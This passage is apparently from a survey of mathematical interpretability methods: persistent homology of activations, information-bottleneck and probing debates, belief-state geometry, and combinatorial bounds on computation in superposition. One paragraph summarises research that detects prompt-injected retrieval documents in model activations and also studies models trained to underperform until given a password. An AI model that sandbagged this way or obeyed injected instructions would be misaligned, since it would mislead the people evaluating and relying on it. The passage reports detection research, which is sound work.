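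In "Topology of Deep Neural Networks", Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim trained at least 30 networks for each architecture, with four to ten layers and up to 50 neurons per layer, until every training point was classified correctly. The Betti numbers of each class usually fell, layer by layer, towards those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops in a dataset of linked rings lasted longest. In networks with fewer layers, most of the simplification happened in the last layers.

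Naitzat and colleagues found the same ranking on real data. For images of handwritten zeros, the sum of β₀, β₁ and β₂ at one fixed scale was:

| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Naitzat and colleagues explain that ReLU sets all negative numbers to zero, so a layer can collapse a complicated region to a single point. Tanh is a homeomorphism, so it cannot change topology in exact arithmetic. They attribute the changes they saw with tanh to rounding, which turns values very close to 1 into exactly 1.

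Leaky ReLU is a problem for this explanation. It multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, so it has a continuous inverse and is a homeomorphism, like tanh. It also has no flat ends where rounding could merge different values. Between layers of equal width with invertible weights, it cannot change a Betti number, yet the measured Betti numbers fell much faster than with tanh. This is probably because the measurements use a fixed scale, so two pieces that a layer squeezes close together count as one even though a gap remains. Some of the simplification that Naitzat and colleagues recorded is therefore probably geometric rather than topological.

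### Linked classes and deep networks

The Betti numbers of two separate rings are the same whether or not the rings interlock. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) therefore studies the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. The paper proves that a plain feedforward network cannot separate linked classes if it has a monotonic activation function, such as tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU, and no layer wider than the data's dimension.

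If a flat boundary separated the two classes at the end, each class could shrink to a point on its own side, so the linking number would have to be zero. But no layer can bring it to zero:

- An invertible linear map preserves the linking number, except perhaps for its sign.
- For an increasing activation function σ, we can slide every point x in a straight line to σ(x). If a coordinate of one point starts below that of another, it cannot overtake it on the way. The classes therefore never collide, and the linking number can change only in a collision.
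- A weight matrix that is not invertible flattens the space and makes linked curves intersect. No later layer can separate points that have become identical.

ReLU can therefore merge pieces and fill holes, but it cannot unlink classes at this width. Olah's example, a disc inside a ring, is the two-dimensional version of the same problem, so ReLU networks with two neurons per layer also fail on it. Pandey (2023) had suggested in *Topological understanding of Neural Networks* that they would succeed.

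A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, removes the obstruction by letting a network compute x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|, which folds the space along a coordinate. One extra dimension, attention, or the non-monotonic activation function GELU also removes it. Ren and Lim trained networks with three neurons per layer on two linked rings. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while the best networks with skip connections reached 100% at every depth from three to eight layers. Transformers have skip connections, attention and very wide layers, so the theorem helps to explain why such designs work but is little help in understanding what a particular transformer has learned.

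Ren and Lim also found linked loops between classes of photographs, such as birds and deer, but only after projecting the images from 3,072 dimensions to three. Closed curves in 3,072 dimensions can always be separated without cutting them, so the projection may have created the links. They describe this evidence as correlational.

*Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) uses folding to show how depth limits the decision region, the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. A layer can fold each side of a d-dimensional cube into m equal parts, so that mᵈ small cubes land on top of one another, and the next layer can fold the result again. Any pattern that the final layers produce on the folded cube then appears, up to reflection, in every small cube of the original input.

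With two-dimensional inputs, five folding layers of eight neurons each produce about a million copies of the pattern, while a single folding layer of 40 neurons produces 400. In general, the Betti numbers of the decision region can grow exponentially with the size of a deep network, but only polynomially if the number of layers is fixed. The upper bound comes from counting the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. These results show what a network can do with some choice of weights, but training may never produce those weights.

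### Activations as clouds of points

Olah spent years on the topological approach but eventually had more success with directions and circuits. Other researchers have since applied persistent homology to language models, where they do not know the correct Betti numbers in advance.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared clean prompts with poisoned ones, in which a retrieved document contained hidden instructions. Each point was the activation at a prompt's last token. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations from each kind of prompt and described every sample's barcode with 41 statistics. Poisoned activations joined up at larger distances in all six models. They usually formed fewer, longer-lasting loops, although the number of loops followed no clear pattern in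 the largest model. Two models that the group had trained to underperform until given a password showed a similar contrast.

A simple classifier using the barcode statistics separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly. In Mistral 7B, the best linear classifier on raw activations reached 99.5% at layer 1 and 100% at the other four layers tested. Even this small difference comes from an unfair comparison, because the topological classifier classified batches of 4,096 activations and the linear ones classified single activations. Averaging over thousands of prompts could make a much weaker signal look perfect.

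The most informative statistic was the average distance at which pieces join. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIPS* that these distances are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. The main finding is therefore that poisoned activations are more spread out, and a simpler measure of spacing might show this too. The poisoned prompts may also simply have been more varied, because the injected instructions came from several collections. Fay and colleagues do not interpret the loops.

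In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison with simple measures. They fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both, and computed barcodes for the same 750 prompts at successive checkpoints. The loops changed most near the start of training, peaking around step 20 in Gemma-3-1B. The early peak also appeared in three simpler measurements: the movement of the cloud's centre, the cloud's variance, and the average distance between points.

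These measurements soon returned to their baseline, but the loops kept changing. The changes could reflect a continuing reorganisation that only persistent homology detects, or small movements of activations that hardly affect the model. The models' behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, because three of the four refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed written reasoning instead of activations. The researchers used a pretrained language model to turn each step into a vector, then added a code for the step's position in a chain, tree or graph, depending on the prompting method. On school maths problems, chains had 67% accuracy and an average of 0.08 loops, while graphs had 79% accuracy and an average of 0.70 loops. But the position codes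 encode the layout of the reasoning, so graphs might produce more loops regardless of the steps' content. Loop counts also predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to an intervention. They treated the activations of all the tokens in a question as a cloud of points, and used seven statistics from its barcode to detect ambiguous questions. The F1 score averaged 78.6% over eight models, compared with 75.5% for a probe on seven selected neurons, although the neuron probe scored higher on three of the models. The main results do not include a probe on the full activation or a classifier that uses only the question's length.

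Jiang and colleagues then steered two models towards asking for clarification, adding a caveat or declining to answer. Their method produced such responses 51% of the time, compared with 27% for steering based on seven neurons. The steering vector is an ordinary difference of means, and topology only determines which example questions go into the two averages. They report no version that selects examples by the similarity of their activations, so the improvement might come from using similar questions, however they are chosen. All four of these studies supply statistics that distinguish one set of points from another, but none identifies a mechanism.

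### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Many topological arguments assume that the data lie on or near a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson et al., 2025) tests this for the vectors in a model's embedding table. On a smooth manifold of dimension n, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point should grow roughly like rⁿ. Doubling r should give about twice as many neighbours on a curve and four times as many on a surface. A graph of the number of neighbours against r, with both axes logarithmic, should then be roughly a straight line with slope n.

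The researchers looked for tokens where the slope changes in a way that a manifold with low curvature would not allow. They also tested a weaker assumption, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle, under which the apparent dimension can differ between small and large distances. They found tokens that violated each assumption in all four language models they examined. A token that passes the test may still have an irregular neighbourhood, and a sharply bent manifold might fail it. The result concerns the embedding table as a whole, so one variable, such as Haiku's character count, could still follow a smooth curve in a later layer.

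### Cost, noise and interventions

Persistent homology takes a lot of computation. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 11 billion possible triangles, and finding voids requires tetrahedra as well. Naitzat and colleagues needed at most ten minutes to train one of their small networks, but up to 30 minutes to compute one Betti number for a layer with 50 neurons. Betti numbers also depend on the scale at which they are computed. The handwritten zeros, before any layer had processed them, had total Betti numbers of 525, 6 and 1 at three different scales.

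A barcode changes only slightly when every point moves slightly, but one stray point can change it a lot. Adding a point at the centre of the weekday circle, at distance 1 from all seven days, fills in the loop at 1 instead of 1.950. Unrelated variation can also obscure the loop. If each activation varies randomly in 4,096 other dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each, typical distances between days rise to between 4.6 and 4.9, and the loop becomes much harder to detect. A probe can give those dimensions a weight of zero, but the ordinary distance includes them all.

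Even a clear loop does not show how to change the model. The weekday barcode contains two distances for the loop, but steering from Monday to Tuesday requires a direction in activation space. To find that direction, the researcher has to go back to the original points, identify the plane of the circle and work out which position represents which day. Gurnee and colleagues could intervene on Haiku's counting curve because they knew which point represented which count.

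Fay and colleagues defend persistent homology as a way to compare models. An SAE's latents are specific to one set of weights, while a barcode can summarise clouds of activations from models of different widths, without matching neurons or directions. Rotating the activations leaves the barcode unchanged, which is useful because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Using ratios of distances also removes the effect of uniform scaling.

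Uneven stretching is harder to deal with. If we shrink the weekday circle to a tenth of its width along v, the long-lasting loop disappears, leaving only two brief loops, each lasting less than 0.02. The next weight matrix could undo this change exactly, so two models could contain the same information and perform the same computation but have very different barcodes. Comparing checkpoints of one model is safer, as long as fine-tuning does not stretch its activations much.

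## Information theory: what can be read out and how briefly it can be described

Shrinking the weekday circle along one axis can destroy its loop, but anyone who knows how it shrank can still work out the day. Information theory measures what can still be recovered after such a change.

Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

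H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For seven equally likely days, this is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which learning a second variable reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains when we know Y. On the weekday circle every day has its own activation, so the activation carries all 2.81 bits. The coordinate along u carries less, because Tuesday and Sunday share a value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. For six days out of seven, one bit of doubt remains, which leaves 1.95 bits on average.

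This loss is an example of the data-processing inequality. If we compute Z from Y alone, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z), so processing Y cannot add information about X.

Entropy also limits how far data can be compressed. The best code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so a model that predicts data well can also be used to encode it in few bits. The description length of the data is the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with it.

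If we shuffle the seven days among the seven points, or apply any other invertible function to the activations, the mutual information is still 2.81 bits because each day still has its own activation. This holds even if the function is an unbreakable cipher. Mutual information measures how much a reader with unlimited skill could recover, so it doesn't measure how hard the information is to read out.

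### The information bottleneck dispute

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied mutual information to whole layers. They proposed that a good layer T keeps what the input X reveals about the label Y and discards the rest, which means minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets the value of label information relative to compression. They argued that a network must compress in order to generalise, meaning to do well on new inputs. A layer that keeps I bits about the input distinguishes roughly 2ᴵ cases, and learning about more cases reliably takes more examples.

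Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that small networks behaved this way. Each input was one of 4,096 twelve-bit patterns, the label was a single bit, and the neurons used tanh activations. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and counted two activation patterns as identical if every neuron fell in the same bin. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then slowly lost information about the input over thousands more.

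They attributed this second, "compression" phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They also noted that a huge number of different networks performed almost equally well, and concluded that trying to interpret single neurons in them "can be meaningless". Olah's group took the opposite view when it began studying circuits three years later.

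In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; first presented in 2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU instead of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. A single neuron h = tanh(wx) shows why, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution and h sorted into 30 bins between −1 and 1. The estimated information about x is about 2.6 bits when w = 0.1, because h stays within a few central bins. It rises to 4.9 bits when w = 1 and falls to 1.2 bits when w = 100, because almost every h is then in one of the two outermost bins. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights keep spreading the positive activations over more bins.

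The networks had no bins, and in a tanh network with exact arithmetic, different inputs almost always give different activations. Every layer therefore holds all log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about which pattern it received, both before and after training. Saxe and colleagues also found similar compression when they trained on all the data at once, which removed the randomness that was supposed to cause it. In their networks, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about that part, but they lost it during fitting rather than in a later phase.

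The argument became heated during peer review. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and they produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a limited set of values. This built the bins into the network, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. Binning alone therefore does not explain the compression originally reported, but hidden layers do not compress in all networks.

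A later review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), describes evidence that the fall in mutual information is essentially a geometric effect of activations moving closer together. With bins of a fixed width, more activations then fall into the same bin, which registers as lost information. Similarly, persistent homology at a fixed distance counts two pieces as joined when a layer has only moved them closer together.

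In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to language models. They scaled each activation to length one, scored its closeness to a set of random directions, and computed the entropy of the averaged scores. Almost every long context occurs only once, so they measured information about single tokens and runs of up to four tokens. As the open model OLMo2 7B trained, its activations first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the preceding text. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter version never compressed properly.

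Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with benchmark scores at 0.52. The amount of information about which of two answers people prefer correlated more strongly, at 0.76. These correlations don't show that compression improves a model. The estimator uses only the directions of activations, at a resolution the researchers choose, so it too measures how activations cluster.

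*What do your logits know?* (2026) points to evidence that even late layers contain very rich information, and notes that residual connections tend to inhibit compression. Activations can still cluster by token, because small differences within each cluster can preserve much of the other information. The remaining dispute is mostly about how activations are arranged at a chosen resolution, which is a narrower subject than the original theory of why deep learning works.

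### What does a successful probe show?

Researchers who use probes face the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can extract anything that the activations determine. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all contexts. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined

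selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but was far better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

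A control task measures the activations as well as the probe, which matters in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it looked the least selective of the probes compared. Another test in the paper had indicated the opposite.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information a representation R carries about a property T, then any probe q gives a lower bound:

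I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits. If a weekday probe always gives the correct day a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 2.81 − 0.15 = 2.66 bits of information about the day. The error in the bound is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

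They then showed that one can learn little about the network from such an estimate. The language model BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover each sentence from its activations. By the data-processing inequality, the activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text, and the best possible probe would do equally well on either.

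Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a table that gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

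### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues proposed a suitable quantity in 2020. They fix a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear classifiers, and ask how much the best of them gains from seeing the activation h:

H_V(Y|h) = the lowest average loss of any reader in V that sees h

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing h. The calculation resembles Pimentel and colleagues' bound, but the limits on the reader are now part of the definition.

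For example, a reader with unlimited skill can get 0.99 bits from the weekday circle about whether the day is Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. But these three days alternate with others around the circle, so the best linear classifier with a logistic output gets only about 0.04 bits. If we rearrange the days so that the three are next to each other, a straight line separates them from the rest and the linear classifier gets all 0.99 bits. The rearrangement is invertible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, but the linear classifier can now use about 25 times as much of it.

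Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, even though mutual information cannot under the data-processing inequality. This explains how Alain and Bengio could find properties easier to extract from deeper layers when those layers had no new information about the image.

The choice of V can greatly change how much can be read out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rare features that share one dimension, as in the toy models where features form pairs of opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder accounts for nearly all of the variance in each one, while no linear decoder can account for more than half.

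Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder could recover from its output in nine image classifiers. They trained the decoder to reconstruct the small patches of input that the layer had just processed. In seven of the networks, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. Larger decoders recovered more, so these figures partly reflect the decoder. Comparisons between trained and random weights depended less on the decoder. In 18 of 20 tests, the linear decoder and the largest one agreed on whether trained weights preserved more of the input than random weights did.

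Description length offers another way to measure ease. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov replaced a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver train the same probe as the labels arrive, and use its current predictions to encode the next ones:

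L = −Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where qᵢ is a probe trained only on the labels before yᵢ. In practice, they retrain it after each block of labels and not after every one.

Suppose a probe guesses the weekday at random until it has seen 50 examples, then makes no mistakes. The first 50 labels take 2.81 bits each to encode, or 140 bits in total, and the rest take none. If the representation were scrambled invertibly so that the probe needed 500 examples, the total would be 1,404 bits. The final accuracy would still be 100%, and the mutual information would be unchanged.

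Random tags have long descriptions because the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. Voita and Titov tested their method in Hewitt and Liang's setting, using a default probe with low selectivity, and argue that description length removes the need to tune the probe. Like high accuracy, a short description does not show that the network uses the property.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

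Description length can also help decide how large an SAE's dictionary should be. Ayonrinde and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should treat an SAE as a method for compressing activations, and prefer the SAE that gives the shortest description at a given level of error. The usual measure, the number of active latents, favours very large dictionaries of very specific latents. In the extreme case, an SAE could give every training example its own latent, so that only one was active at a time, and nobody would learn anything about the structure of the data.

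If k of m latents are active and we write each strength with b bits, a simple code needs

log₂ C(m, k) + kb

bits per activation, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. Take b = 8 and suppose that two SAEs reconstruct activations equally well:

| Latents in dictionary | Active latents | Bits to name them | Bits for strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 266 | 256 | 522 |
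| 16.8 million | 20 | 419 | 160 | 579 |

The larger SAE is sparser but needs a longer description, because picking out each latent from a larger set takes more bits. The receiver also needs the dictionary, but its size matters less when the same dictionary describes more activations.

The totals depend on the code. A better code would give shorter names to latents that are active more often, and how precisely we must record the strengths depends on how much error we allow. Compression does not guarantee that the latents match what the network represents. For example, seven separate weekday latents don't show that the network represents the days in a circle, yet naming the active one takes only 2.81 bits on average, the minimum possible.

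### Beliefs about a hidden state

The information bottleneck assigns each layer two numbers but does not determine what the compressed representation should look like. Computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, is more specific. It shows that an ideal predictor must distinguish two pasts if and only if they imply different probabilities for the future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used the theory to predict the arrangement of a transformer's activations before examining them.

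They generated training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can keep a belief η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 stands for a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

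One example is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit R".

| Tokens seen | Belief (0, 1, R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

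All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A network that discarded the difference would predict that later token less accurately, so training on next-token prediction alone favors keeping the full belief.

Shai and colleagues first tested a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. They trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear map from the final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they paired activations with the wrong beliefs, the map sent every activation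 to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a product of the fitting.

The second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between pairs of beliefs closely matched distances between the corresponding points in the transformer, with an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The transformer therefore represented distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token.

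For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues could recover the whole arrangement only by combining the activations of all layers. They explain that the last layer has to provide only the next-token probabilities, so earlier layers can hold distinctions that matter for later tokens.

These maps are linear probes, so the lessons of the probing debate apply. The input already contained the information, since the correct belief is a function of the tokens. The new finding is that a linear probe can extract it from the network's activations. The task alone does not require a linear code, because in 2024 Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. In the same year, Pepper found the predicted arrangements in recurrent networks trained on the same processes.

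Shai and colleagues also suggest that their theory explains why transformers trained on moves in the board game Othello represent the board. The position determines which moves can follow, so an ideal predictor's belief amounts to a representation of the board.

The prediction is much harder to test on ordinary language. The experiments used three to five hidden states and at most three distinct tokens, and the researchers could calculate every correct belief. A realistic model of language would need beliefs with more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could at best hold a compressed version, and the theory does not yet specify what it would discard. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network computes its beliefs with anything like Bayes' rule.

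## Combinatorics: codes, counting and search

Identifying one of seven equally likely days takes 2.81 bits, so three neurons that are either on or off have enough patterns, since 2³ = 8. But a later layer has to read the pattern, and the simplest way to detect a day is to check that all the neurons in its code are on. If Monday's code is neuron 1 and Tuesday's is neurons 1 and 2, the check for Monday also passes on Tuesday. Finding how many neurons are needed to prevent these false detections is a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite sets.

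Suppose each day of the week is coded by a different pair of neurons. Four neurons form only six pairs, but five form ten, so seven days need five neurons. Allowing codes of different sizes doesn't lower this number, because by Sperner's theorem we can choose at most six subsets of four objects if none contains another.

Five neurons are enough to encode seven days as pairs of neurons only if one day occurs at a time. If we draw the neurons as five points and each day's code as a line between two of them, the seven lines always form a triangle. Two of the days in that triangle together switch on both neurons in the third day's code. Overlapping codes therefore depend on sparsity, as superposition does.

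Researchers have used combinatorial arguments to study how networks compute with overlapping codes, how much a network of a given size can compute, and how hard it is to find the circuit behind a behaviour.

### An AND on a shared code

If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single neuron can compute their logical AND. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks do this calculation on several neurons at once. They call the set of neurons that encodes one feature a feature channel, and they call their hypothesis feature channel coding.

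In one example, a layer computes three ANDs: x₃ ∧ x₆, x₂ ∧ x₄ and x₇ ∧ x₉. The code for x₃ ∧ x₆ is neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have weight 1 into these two neurons and weight 0 into all the others, and every neuron has a bias of −1. When x₃ and x₆ are both 1, neurons 4 and 10 each compute 2 − 1 = 1. When only one of them is 1, the neurons compute 1 − 1 = 0 and stay off.

The codes for the other two ANDs share neuron 2. If x₂ and x₇ are 1 and all other inputs are 0, both ANDs are false, but neuron 2 still switches on. If each code has two neurons and the next layer averages them, it gets 0.5 for both ANDs, halfway between false and true. If each code has six neurons and the codes still share only one, the average is 0.17, which a threshold can easily remove. Longer codes tolerate more overlap but use more of the layer's neurons.

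### Reading codes from trained weights

Adler and colleagues had built this example by hand, so they tested whether ordinary training produces similar codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula that is true if at least one of eight ANDs is true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

They then examined the signs of the first-layer weights, placing the columns for paired inputs side by side and keeping only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In each of these neurons, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights. The neurons where those weights were positive formed the pair's code. The code for x₃ ∧ x₁₁, for instance, was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs and share only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce a much weaker signal than x₃ and x₁₁ do.

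Neurons with a negative output weight help cancel that signal. Their paired inputs tend to have weights of opposite sign, which offset each other when both inputs are present. If only one input of a pair is present, it can switch the neuron on, which counts against the answer "true".

Sorting the columns in this way requires knowing the formula. To recover an unknown formula, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each input to the other input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this method almost always recovered every pair without running the network. The researchers had chosen the formula themselves, so they had an unusually clear test of success.

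The network had sixteen neurons, enough to give each of the eight ANDs its own, yet after training neuron 4 belonged to four codes. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber separate ones. They have not proved this, but the result shows that a network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to avoid sharing them.

### Accuracy when the codes no longer fit

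They trained networks on formulas made of four-input ANDs, or clauses, to see what happens when space does run out. The networks had 32 inputs and 16 to 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had 2 to 64 clauses. For each clause, they counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of the clause's inputs. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 of these coding neurons, compared with the two or so expected if the weights' signs were random.

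There is a limit to how many coding neurons fit. Let j be the number of hidden neurons, ℓ the number of inputs and k the number of clauses. About half of the neurons have a positive output weight. In each of these, about half of the ℓ input weights are positive, because if all of them were, four inputs from different clauses would look just like one complete clause. That leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. A coding neuron uses four of them for its clause, so if we ignore overlap between clauses, the average number of coding neurons per clause is at most about

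(jℓ/4) / 4k = jℓ/16k

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the limit is two, and the trained networks had almost exactly two. At all three network sizes, training errors began to accumulate when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, roughly when there were as many clauses as neurons. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no "Plan B" once the codes stop fitting. The networks began to use more neurons with three positive weights and one negative, apparently as a rough substitute, but still made errors.

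The measured counts match the predicted limit, which is good evidence that the codes matter, but the codes cannot be the whole mechanism. In one set of training runs, the number of coding neurons stopped rising by the second pass through the data. The error disappeared only later, as the neurons with negative output weights changed their sign patterns.

### How much n neurons can compute

Those networks started to fail at about one clause per neuron, so they hardly reached computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this is possible for the task of computing the AND of every pair of m inputs when only a few inputs are active.

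In this construction, each neuron receives weight 1 from a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it switches on when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read x ∧ y, we average all the neurons whose subsets contain both x and y. If x and a third input z are active but y is not, only the neurons that also receive z switch on wrongly. They are a small share of the neurons averaged, so the error is small.

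Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. A probe can therefore find an AND that the network never learned to use.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, gave the first lower bounds on network size for computation in superposition, proving them for networks that compute m′ chosen ANDs of input pairs. Two networks of the same design that compute different lists of ANDs must have different weights, so the weights need enough bits to distinguish all the possible lists. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, and about 2^189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 different pairs. Almost every such list therefore needs about 189,000 bits of weights or more. A network that stored those bits as 8-bit weights in one square matrix would need at least 154 neurons, compared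 with 10,000 if each AND had its own neuron.

In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits to compute m′ features. A network with n neurons has about n² weights per layer, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many. A more careful version of the proof allows the network to make errors on some inputs.

| Result | Task | Order of neurons |
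|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of m inputs, each input separate | A power of log m |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of m inputs, inputs in superposition | √m, times powers of log m |
| Hänni and colleagues | Many layers of logic, each m features wide | m^(2/3), times powers of log m |
| Adler and Shavit, necessary | m′ chosen pairs | √(m′ log m′) |
| Adler and Shavit, sufficient | m′ chosen pairs | √m′ · log m′ |

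The second row gives about m²/2 ANDs from only about √m neurons. This is compatible with the fourth row because a network that computes every pair does not need to specify a choice of pairs. That choice is encoded in the vectors that later read the ANDs, and the counts in the first two rows exclude the entries of those vectors. As Shi and colleagues note in their survey, the lower bound applies to a network design that can perform every task in a family.

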